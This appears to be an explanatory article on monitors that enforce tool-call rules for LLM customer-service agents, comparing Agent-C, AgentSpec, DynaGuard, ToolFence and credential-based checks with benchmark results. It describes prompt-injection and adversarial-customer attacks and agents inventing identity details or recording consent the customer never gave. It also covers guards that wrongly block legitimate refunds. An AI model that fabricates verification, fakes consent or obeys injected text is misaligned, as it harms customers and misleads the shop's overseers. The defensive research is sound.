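The record has to come from the tools to be accurate, because a model can invent a step, as Mistral Large 3 did with the sofa inspection. The data must also stay accurate until the call runs. Suppose the monitor confirms that nobody has refunded the kettle, and a moment later an employee refunds it by hand. The agent's refund then also goes through, and the customer gets $90 in total.

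If a monitor refuses when in doubt, a technical failure leads to a delay for the customer. The software denied or postponed the action in all 200 of Fatmi's tests in which the decision timed out or someone had activated an emergency stop. An attacker who overloads such a monitor can stop the shop's refunds but cannot obtain one.

### How Agent-C checks Rule 1

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, is a monitor for rules about the order of tool calls. Its rule language has statements for "before", "after" and "in sequence", as well as for conditions on all calls or on at least one. For `get_order`, the shop could write Rule 1 roughly like this:

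```
before(
    get_order(order), true,
    v: verify_user(),
    output(v) == state(owner(order))
)
```

Under this rule, any `get_order` call needs an earlier `verify_user` call that returned the order's owner. `true` makes the rule apply to every order. `output(v)` is the result of the earlier call, and `state(...)` is a value that software looks up in the shop's database just before the proposed call. The shop would write the same rule for `refund`.

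Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or about the existence of a step:

∀t: tool(t) = get_order → ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = verify_user ∧ output(t′) = owner(t)

Here owner(t) is the owner of the order in step t. Agent-C also translates the trace. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, then checks whether the trace plus the proposed call has at least one continuation that obeys the rules. Requiring every continuation to obey them would be too strict, because almost any trace can be continued in a way that breaks them.

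Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle mentions order 7402 in her first message and the model immediately proposes `get_order`.

1. Software looks up the order's owner, customer 318, and provisionally adds the call to the trace as step 1.
2. The rule requires a verification before step 1. No continuation can supply one, so the formulas cannot all be true, and Agent-C discards the call before the tool runner receives it.
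3. The model proposes `verify_user` with an email address and postcode. The formulas can all be true, so the call runs. It returns customer 318.
4. The model proposes `get_order` again, now as step 2. The result of step 1 matches the owner, and the call runs. An order that belongs to customer 502 would stay closed.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies and Agent-C releases a call, the trace with that call added also complies. Here, "complies" means only that the run can still end in accordance with the rules. The proof works mainly because the algorithm releases the model's calls only after Z3 returns "yes". A call's result cannot break a rule afterwards, because rules may refer only to the results of earlier calls.

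The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during the run. This was true in the experiments, but a real shop's website and staff use the same database as the agent.

The shop's other two rules are harder to enforce with Agent-C. Its trace contains only tool calls, so the shop could apply Rule 2 only if the agent sent its replies through a tool. Its language has no direct way to count steps, so Rule 3 needs a separate counter.

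### Finding another call after a rejection

When Agent-C discards a call, it has to get a different one from the model. The most direct method is to mask the forbidden tokens so that the model can't produce them. For example, software could block the tool names `get_order` and `refund` until the customer has passed the check. This works if whether a call is allowed depends only on the tool's name. If it also depends on who owns the order, the software needs the order number, which the model produces after the tool's name.

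Agent-C therefore uses masking only to make the model produce well-formed calls, and checks the rules once a call is complete. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes the call's tokens and samples again from where the call began, with a penalty on the choices that led to the violation. Without the penalty, a model at temperature zero would produce the same call again.

Sampling again cannot cause a violation, but it may not produce an allowed call. If the model proposed a forbidden call 90% of the time and the tries were independent, five tries in a row would all fail with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. An attacker with that much influence could stop the agent from making progress but could not make it run a forbidden call.

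Masking and partial deletion require the probabilities of all possible tokens, which providers of commercial models do not reveal. For these models, Agent-C discards the whole response and queries the model again with the full context. Kamath and colleagues compared this full re-prompting with partial deletion on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model completed 42.1% of retail tasks with partial deletion and 36.5% with full re-prompting, which also discarded about 14 times as many output tokens. Conformance was 100% with both methods because it depends on the check, not on how the software obtains the next proposal.

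If Agent-C runs out of tries, it inserts a call to a tool named `emit_error`, which changes nothing in the shop. The call adds a message with possible reasons for the failure to the model's context. The model may then take a different approach, such as asking the customer for her email address, but it doesn't have to. The limit on tries applies to each step separately, so an agent could collect error messages indefinitely unless the shop also limits the number of steps.

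The model can also break a rule by stopping too early. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation email after every refund. Agent-C allows the refund because a confirmation can still follow. If the model then writes a closing reply without sending the email, software adds an end marker to the trace and runs the check again. The rule can no longer be satisfied, so the run ends in an error state and Agent-C does not pass on the model's reply.

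The refund has already gone through, but the customer still has no confirmation. The proof covers only runs that end normally, as expected given the limits on what a monitor can enforce. The shop therefore has to decide what happens after an error. For example, ordinary software could send the email.

### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, two 2025 models since replaced by newer ones. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each area, in which the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids. Across all 199 tasks, the share of runs that followed the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

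These totals combine ordinary and hostile customers. The next table covers the ordinary tasks alone, where conformance with Agent-C was again 100% throughout.

| Model and area | Conformance without Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
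| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Agent-C raises the completion rate even though it only rejects calls. One reason is that a rejection gives the model another chance to find the correct step. Another is that a run counts as completed only if it also conformed to the policy, so without Agent-C, a run that finishes the task but violates the policy counts as a failure. The gains are small, and the 1.5-point gain for Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks is about as large as the reported variation between trials.

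The difference is larger on the adversarial tasks. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the policy in 4 of the 17 retail attacks and 8 of the 17 airline attacks, and the attacker achieved the forbidden goal in 5 retail attacks and 2 airline attacks. GPT-5 without Agent-C conformed in 71% of retail runs and 78% of airline runs, and the attacker succeeded in 4% and 2%, respectively. With Agent-C, both models conformed every time and no attack reached its goal.

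The case for Agent-C rests on its design, which lets no call through without a successful check. Seventeen attacks without a violation would be weak evidence on their own, but the proof also covers attacks and models that nobody has tried. The experiment tests the implementation. A score of 99% rather than 100% would have meant that the software had a bug or that a condition of the proof did not hold.

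Neither the proof nor the experiment shows that the encoded rules are sufficient. τ-bench requires the customer's explicit consent before certain changes, but Agent-C's trace does not include the conversation. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer has agreed. An agent that calls this tool without asking the customer follows the encoded rule but breaks the real policy, and the trace looks the same as it would if the customer had agreed.

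The researchers also had Sonnet 4.5 translate the written retail policy into Agent-C's language. With these rules, Qwen3-8B conformed in all runs and completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same results as with the hand-written rules. Translating policies this way could save developers much work. But the test used only ordinary customers, who do not look for gaps in the rules.

### Rules in code or a second model as judge

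Agent-C is not the only way to check proposed steps. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a simpler rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The shop's version of Rule 1 might be:

```
rule @verify_first
trigger get_order
check !owner_verified
enforce stop
end
```

Before the agent calls `get_order`, a function written by the developer determines whether the order's owner has passed the identity check. If not, the software stops the run. A rule can instead have the software ask a person, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider provides a guarantee only if the software also checks the corrected step.

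In Wang and colleagues' own tests, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of household-robot tasks, but the completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds. For an agent that runs code, the rules flagged 333 of 364 risky programs (91%), leaving out two categories whose programs lacked the flaw in question, but only 3 of 25 programs that leak information through side channels, such as their running time. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of these same risks, so unfamiliar risks would probably be harder to catch.

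The software applies a rule the same way every time, but the rule may not fully describe the danger. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the household rules, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous actions. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used three default AgentSpec rules as a baseline, covering file deletion, outgoing web requests and access to system files. None of them covered the failures the study was designed to detect, such as an agent gradually changing its goal.

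A second language model can judge such cases without a separate rule for each one. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trained models to read a written policy and a conversation and decide whether the agent has broken the policy. The paper cites Air Canada, which was held liable for a refund its chatbot had wrongly offered. No check on tool calls would have prevented this, because the mistake was in the text of a reply. The shop's Rule 2 has the same difficulty, and such a judge could help recognise refund terms.

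But the judge's decisions are themselves probabilistic. On 543 test conversations with unfamiliar policies, the best DynaGuard model had an F1 score of 73.1%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations the judge finds. If the two were equal, the judge would miss about 27% of violations. Some test cases require counting, which a few lines of code can do without error. For example, one rule applies only after the customer has used a certain word four times.

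A judge also reads text that an attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to influence the judge as well as the agent. Changing the written policy may not correct the judge's mistakes. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a newer model of this type, warns that a judge may not adapt to a new policy in its prompt. Its developers trained the model on the same content under different policies to make it follow the current policy more closely.

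Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with both alternatives, using open-weight agents. These are the retail results for Qwen3-32B:

| Guard | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Ordinary tasks completed | Conformance, attacks | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 66.7% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
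| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 0% |

DynaGuard blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed fewer tasks than with no guard, and it still let violations through. In one run, the agent opened an order for a customer it had not authenticated. The attacker also achieved its goal slightly more often with DynaGuard than without it, but the test used 17 attacks repeated three times, so the difference could be due to chance.

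The comparison is less convincing for AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues argue that its rules cannot refer to data held by the tools, and report that it failed to enforce the limits on flight cancellations. However, AgentSpec's checks are ordinary Python functions that receive the earlier steps, and a developer could write one that queries a database. The 84% may therefore reflect how the researchers wrote the rules for a competing system more than what AgentSpec can express. In one comparison, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, completing 38.7% of the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B against 35.8%, though only 79.3% of those runs conformed to the policy.

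Agent-C's checks also take time. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard.

### Permission checks inside the tool

The shop can also put the check in the tool. After confirming the customer's identity, `verify_user` would create a signed credential for customer 318, and the shop's software would keep it outside the model's context. `get_order` would verify the signature and return only that customer's orders. An agent that called `get_order` first would get an error, because there would be no credential yet.

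The sequence of the proposed calls then doesn't matter. The agent would not see the customer's order if the call failed, but the formula for Rule 1 would still count the call as a violation because it forbids any `get_order` call before verification. The shop should then define `access` as a call that succeeds. A tool can also check permission and carry out the action in a single database transaction, so that an employee can't refund the kettle between the check and the agent's own refund.

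Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, apply this approach to software that manages bookings for many hotels. They assume that the attacker fully controls the agent, including which tools it calls and with what inputs, but cannot forge signatures or change the server. For a user p who may see the hotels in the set E(p), their security goal is

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(h), over all hotels h in E(p)

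where σ is any sequence of tool calls and Rows(σ) is all the data it returns. Because the goal covers every sequence, it does not depend on control flow at all.

Conventional software would offer a tool such as `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)` and check that the user has access to the requested hotel. If the user manages several hotels, an attacker who influences the agent can make it choose a hotel other than the one the user is working on, and the check will still pass. Baig and colleagues therefore remove `hotel_id` from the tool. The server reads the permitted hotels from a signed credential, so the model cannot choose a different one.

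The researchers compared the designs in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In one set of trials, the user gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's data. With the conventional tool, the agent requested that data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time. Three versions of GPT-5.6 never made the request. When the researchers kept the conventional tool but added an instruction not to retrieve other hotels' data, no data leaked in 33 trials. With that few trials, the true leak rate for those models and that instruction could still be as high as about 10%.

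With `hotel_id` removed, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel, but the agent still obtained another hotel's data in 12 of 56 trials because the test stored the current hotel where some agents could change it. This violated the condition that the monitor's data must be accurate. The real system uses a signed credential instead, and its server refused all seven kinds of missing, altered or forged credential that the researchers tried.

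The formal goal is weaker than the experiment suggests, because it only restricts a user to the hotels they have permission to see. The conventional design already meets this goal, since the server checks that permission. The tighter restriction to one hotel comes from the session. Similarly, a credential for customer 318 stops the shop's agent from accessing other customers' orders, but it does not determine which of her orders the agent should refund.

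Baig and colleagues also found that a check on the main record may not cover everything a call returns. In one pair of linked tables, 15.7% of rows pointed to a record belonging to another hotel, often with a guest's name and telephone number. Their software therefore filters every table a query uses. The shop would have to do the same if `get_order` returned, for example, the account details of a friend who received the parcel.

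Even then, the guarantee depends on where the filter runs. In the stronger version, the database rejects any query that bypasses the filter. The hotel company used a weaker version, in which all queries are supposed to go through one piece of application code. Any other code that opens its own database connection can read everything.

### Permission for one exact call

A credential for a whole account still allows many different calls. *ToolFence* describes a monitor between the model and the tools that uses much narrower permissions. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the source or exact value of every sensitive input, and how many times the agent may make the call. In the shop, a permission might allow one refund of $45 for order 7402 to the original card.

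Ordinary software then compares each proposed call with the list. It reserves the permission before the call runs, so an identical second call fails. If it is unclear whether the first call succeeded, the permission stays reserved until someone finds out.

One experiment measured how much each part of a permission helps to block unauthorised actions. The researchers collected an agent's proposed actions, then added others that came at the wrong stage of a task or repeated an earlier action. On banking tasks, permissions that named only the tool let through 89.3% of the unauthorised proposals. Checking the source of the inputs reduced this to 84.5%, checking the stage of the task to 45.2%, and limiting the number of uses to 6.0%. None of these checks rejected a legitimate proposal. The size of each reduction depends on how many violations of each kind were added, but a list of permitted tools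 clearly does little to enforce the order of steps.

If a task turns out to need a step that the initial list omits, ToolFence has an isolated language model decide whether to grant a new permission, so this part of the system is probabilistic. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, removing this step reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, while the attack success rate fell only slightly, from 5.1% to 4.8%. Having a model judge every call instead was slower and let 7.0% of attacks through.

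On AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks against Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero, while ordinary task completion fell by only two percentage points. It did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that develop over many steps, where the success rate fell from 76.3% to 29.4%. According to the paper, an attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful action seems necessary for the task, and the reviewing model may then approve it. Checking permissions exactly in software helps little if a model can be persuaded to issue the wrong ones.

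ToolFence also treats the user's request as trustworthy. In the permissions experiment, all five unauthorised proposals that passed every check came from one task, whose request already contained the attacker's account number. In a public shop, any customer could be the attacker, so `refund` should take the amount and the card from the shop's record of the order.

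## What can still go wrong when the order of steps is enforced

Suppose a monitor blocks every call that would break Rule 1, replies about refund terms wait for a policy search, and code ends each run at step 20. The shop can still lose money or fail its customers. A rule may be wrong, or the monitor may check the right rule against false information. After a blocked call, the agent may give up on a customer who qualifies for a refund. An attacker may also succeed without a forbidden step, by using hostile text to lead the agent to the wrong decision about a permitted one.

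### Rules that do not match the policy

The shop wants a policy search before any statement of refund terms. Suppose a developer asks a language model to write this in temporal logic and gets

G (terms → F search)

The formula is well formed and mentions the right events, but it requires only that whenever the agent states terms, it searches at that step or later. An agent that promises a 60-day limit and then looks up the policy therefore complies. The monitor would enforce this rule perfectly and log no violations.

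Such mistakes used to be very common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on Planetarium, a benchmark from 2024, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations had the correct meaning, although the syntax was usually valid. Newer models almost certainly do better. Planetarium also tested a different kind of translation, into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems by their starting situation, possible actions and goal. The figures are therefore better evidence that a translation with valid syntax can still be wrong than an estimate of how often a model would get the shop's rules wrong today.

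Automatic translation did much better in Agent-C's test, where generated rules matched hand-written ones on both task completion and conformance. Kamath and colleagues note that the two sets were not identical, and that the generated rules tended to add checks that the rules for other tools already covered.

This test could detect rules that are too strict, because they block honest customers and would have lowered the completion rate. It could miss rules that are too loose, like the formula above, since these don block honest customers and the completion rate can stay the same. The 100% conformance figure is informative only if the researchers measured it against the hand-written rules, because Agent-C conforms to whatever rules it enforces. In the AgentSpec experiments, the household rules that o1 wrote missed 29% of the dangerous actions, which is some evidence that models do write loose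 rules.

Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but they cannot resolve ambiguities in the policy itself. If the policy allows refunds "within 30 days", someone at the shop has to decide whether the 30 days start at purchase or at delivery.

The best safeguard is to test the rules on permitted and forbidden example traces before relying on them. A shop manager who cannot read temporal logic can still see that "reply with terms → `search_policy`" is in the wrong order. Hashemi Rad and colleagues did something similar for Tool-Guard, the code check that halved the rate of forbidden calls in TACT-Bench. They adapted a published design, wrote the checks by hand from the retail policy, and replayed the 116 tool calls from the correct solutions to their tasks. The checks blocked none of the 27 calls that reached them. They blocked 21 of 23 forbidden calls.

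The two calls that got through show what such checks miss. One sent a password-reset link to an address on the customer's account. Every field looked correct, and the call was wrong only because the customer had said she could no longer open that inbox, which under the policy requires manual recovery. The other was a refund without a return. It matched an approval on the account, and only the conversation showed that the customer was asking for something else. These gaps may account for much of the 7.5% of attacks that still led to a forbidden call with Tool-Guard in place.

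If a rule depends on what the customer has said, software has to record the relevant fact in a format it can check. For example, before sending a reset link, the shop could use a form to ask the customer whether she still has access to the address.

### Checks that rely on invented information

Rule 1 requires a successful `verify_user` call. If a customer doesn't want to give her email address and postcode, the model may make them up. The call fails and no order opens if the invented values match nobody. But if they happen to match a real customer, the trace shows a successful verification, and the monitor lets the agent open that customer's orders even though the person in the conversation hasn't proved her identity.

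*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,970 runs of τ-bench tasks. The runs used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B from 2025 and GLM-4-9B from 2024, both since superseded. An audit script searched the traces for three kinds of violation, and the table gives the share of runs with each kind.

| Model and area | Invented or ungrounded value | Acted without explicit consent | Acted before authentication |
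|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 14.4% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 45.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 68.9% | 20.7% | 42.4% |

In the retail runs, GPT-OSS-20B never acted before authentication, so a monitor that checked only the order of steps would have flagged no violations. In one run, the customer hesitated to share her details and asked for another way to verify her identity. The agent looked up a placeholder name and postcode instead. According to Sah and colleagues, the tool accepted them, and the run received full marks.

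The figure of 93.7% probably overstates how often the model invented identifiers. The audit counted any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Taken literally, this includes an order number that the customer typed, because no tool had returned it. Such a broad definition would explain why a run that the paper prints as an example of safe recovery belongs to a group with a reported safe completion rate of 0%. In that run, the customer supplied her own user ID and reservation number.

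In two thirds of the runs, the same model also checked each proposed call, but it could not stop the agent from guessing a customer's details. The agent made these guesses in searches for the customer's identity. The checker's instructions required it to approve every such search, since searching is how the agent obtains the identity.

Sah and colleagues propose that code should reject any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. In the shop, this would block the first `verify_user` call of every conversation, because the customer supplies the email address. The rule would also have to accept values from the customer's messages. It would then stop the model from making up an address, but a caller could still type someone else's.

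The shop can avoid both problems by keeping the model out of the identity check. The customer logs in or enters a one-time code on a form, and software passes the result directly to the monitor. The same approach works for consent. A button the customer presses is more reliable than Agent-C's approval tool, which the agent itself called.

### Blocked calls and unfinished tasks

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks for her $45 refund on a new card. The model proposes this, and the monitor blocks it because refunds must go to the original card. The agent should then offer to refund the original card. If it instead apologises and ends the conversation, the customer doesn't get the money the policy entitles her to.

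Agents can still fail to complete tasks safely when checkers block their non-compliant proposals, and the results of Sah and colleagues seem to show that this happens nearly all the time. Their checkers stopped up to 94% of such proposals, yet the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* attributes this to the agents finding other unsafe routes.

The checkers did not cause the low rate of safe completion, which was 0% to 2.6% without a checker and 0% to 5.3% with one. They also hardly changed overall completion, safe or not. The largest drop was from 28.7% to 25.3%, and in some settings completion rose slightly. Safe completion may have been low because the audit counted identifiers that customers had typed, which would have kept the rate near zero whatever the checkers did.

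A rejection also had only a modest effect on the rest of the run. Agents completed 21.3% of the runs with no rejection and no tool error, and 18.7% of those with a rejection alone. The rate fell to 7.7% only when a run had both a rejection and a tool error. The paper also reports that GPT-OSS-20B never recovered from a safety rejection in the retail tasks, but this is based on three cases.

If the checker rejected three proposals in a row at the same step, the software ran the last one anyway. This rules out any guarantee, but it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 checked runs. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results counting those runs as failures, only one outcome changed.

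Agents with a checker made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one. Some of this increase came from a planning step added at the same time. Checks written in ordinary code, such as Tool-Guard, need no model calls.

TACT-Bench gives a much better picture of what happens after a blocked call. Tool-Guard blocked a call in 109 runs (77 attacks and 32 ordinary requests), and 100 of those runs (91.7%) still reached the safe outcome. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested Policy-Guard, a language model that checks each call against the policy and the whole conversation. The table compares the results for both guards with those for Sah and colleagues' checkers and with one result from Agent-C.

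| Check | What decides | Ordinary tasks completed without it | Ordinary tasks completed with it | Good outcome after a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | The agent's own model | 4.9–28.7% | 5.5–26.0% | 7.7–18.7% |
| Policy-Guard | A model from the agent's family | 92.7% | 85.9% | 64.6% |
| Tool-Guard | Code | 92.7% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Agent-C, Qwen3-8B, retail | Logic solver | 11.3% | 42.1% | – |

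The studies define success differently. Sah and colleagues' figures here include tasks that the agent completed unsafely, while Agent-C's figures include only runs that completed the task and followed the policy.

Differences between the agents probably explain much of the conflict. Those in TACT-Bench completed 93% of ordinary requests, so they could usually respond correctly to a rejection. An agent that fails at least 70% of its tasks anyway will fail most of the tasks in which a checker rejects something. More turns would not have helped much. In a separate set of retail runs with GPT-OSS-20B, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased completion from 3.2% to 5.2%, and limits of up to 80 turns brought no further gain.

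The accuracy of the check also matters, because an agent can do little about a mistaken rejection. TACT-Bench offers a fairer comparison here because it tested both guards on the same tasks with the same six agents. Policy-Guard blocked 32.2% of the calls it checked, and Tool-Guard blocked 7.1%. Many of Policy-Guard's blocks were justified or temporary; for example, it often held back a legitimate call until the customer had confirmed it. But in 101 of 1,242 ordinary conversations, it blocked a legitimate call and never approved it, and 100 of those conversations ended in failure. Tool-Guard never blocked a legitimate call.

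Both guards also showed the agent which requirement it had missed and suggested a permitted next step. Sah and colleagues' checkers also gave reasons for their rejections, but the same small models that had proposed the calls generated those reasons.

TACT-Bench also makes recovery easier than it would be in a real shop. Its simulated customer eventually asks for the permitted outcome, whereas a real customer may not know what to ask for. In 9 of the 17 attacks, the agent only has to refrain from the forbidden action.

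Even a small model can do better under enforcement, as Qwen3-8B did with Agent-C. Qwen3-8B is about the size of GLM-4-9B, and the retail tasks came from the same benchmark. Besides rejecting forbidden calls, Agent-C forces every call into a valid format, which small models often get wrong. Part of the gain comes from the counting rule, since only 23.5% of the runs without Agent-C followed the policy. Kamath and colleagues also used a much stronger model to play the customer than Sah and colleagues did.

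The evidence therefore supports enforcing exact rules in code and naming a permitted alternative in each rejection message. It does not show that blocking actions generally leaves tasks undone. If the agent still makes no progress after, say, two rejections, the software can pass the conversation to a person.

However, Policy-Guard also made agents transfer many more customers too early. In a test where an honest task came before the attack, the number of runs in which the agent transferred the customer before finishing that task rose from 1 to 19 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 2 to 29 for GPT-5.6 Sol, out of about 350 runs per model.

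Blocking also doesn't help a customer whom the agent wrongly turns away. In TACT-Bench, agents failed to deliver the legitimate outcome in 22.0% of attacks without a guard and 22.5% with Tool-Guard. For common cases, the shop could offer a button for a refund to the original card, and ordinary code could check the conditions and make the payment. The customer would then get the money even if the agent didn't recover.

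### Permitted steps that carry out a manipulated decision

Suppose someone has put hostile text into the delivery note on the kettle order. It could affect the refund in three ways:

- Control flow: the agent makes a second `refund` call that nobody asked for.
- Data flow: the agent makes the one refund it should, but takes the card number from the note.
- Judgment: the agent refunds the right amount to the right card, but only because the note has persuaded it to accept a claim that it should have rejected.

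Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that a secure agent needs protection against all three. Their term for the first kind of protection is instruction integrity, which requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. (They add a fourth requirement, that tools do only what they declare, which the shop has taken for granted.)

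The shop's flow rules restrict only control flow, and only in the ways someone has written down. For example, a second refund breaks none of the three rules, so the shop needs another rule that limits each order to one refund. Data flow needs the separate measures described earlier, such as a `refund` tool that takes the card from the shop's own records.

Judgment is harder to protect. Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity with a formula. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be added text that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer of someone who reasoned correctly. Then, for every such δ,

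J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ means "with the addition of". Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a higher score because a paper contains praise of itself.

No monitor can enforce this, because the formula compares two runs. A designer also cannot hide the data from the model, as CaMeL hides it from its planner. Qu and colleagues point out that in such tasks the untrusted data is the evidence for the decision, so some model has to read it. Restricting that model to a yes-or-no answer does not help if the question is whether the kettle arrived damaged, because the attacker only needs to manipulate the model into answering "yes".

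Qu and colleagues reviewed eleven defences and found none that guarantees judgment integrity. Five offer partial protection, mostly by trying to detect and remove hostile text. The reviewers give CaMeL full marks for control flow and data flow but none for judgment. The data flow mark is too generous, given the leaks that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking. The judgment mark seems right, because CaMeL fixes which calls can happen but cannot check whether the reader model's answer is correct.

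Under this definition, nobody can decide whether δ is irrelevant without already knowing the correct answer. A false statement that the kettle arrived cracked is highly relevant to the claim, so the definition doesn't cover it, even though the shop loses the same $45. Qu and colleagues also treat the user as trusted. In a public shop, the person who writes the request may be the one trying to influence the decision, and the formula holds that request fixed.

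Human staff can also be fooled by a convincing story, and shops have long had ways to limit the losses. One is to leave less to judgment. Code can compare the delivery date with the 30-day limit and read the price from the order, and no delivery note will change either result. Some questions still need judgment, such as whether an item cracked in transit or in the customer's kitchen. For those, the shop can require the item back before it pays, limit the number of damage claims per account, and have a person review claims above a certain amount. These rules concern steps and amounts, so a monitor can enforce them even when the agent has been misled.

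The shop can also measure how easily irrelevant text sways its agent by adding such text to past claims with known correct answers and counting how often the decision changes. The result would be valid only for the texts the shop tried.
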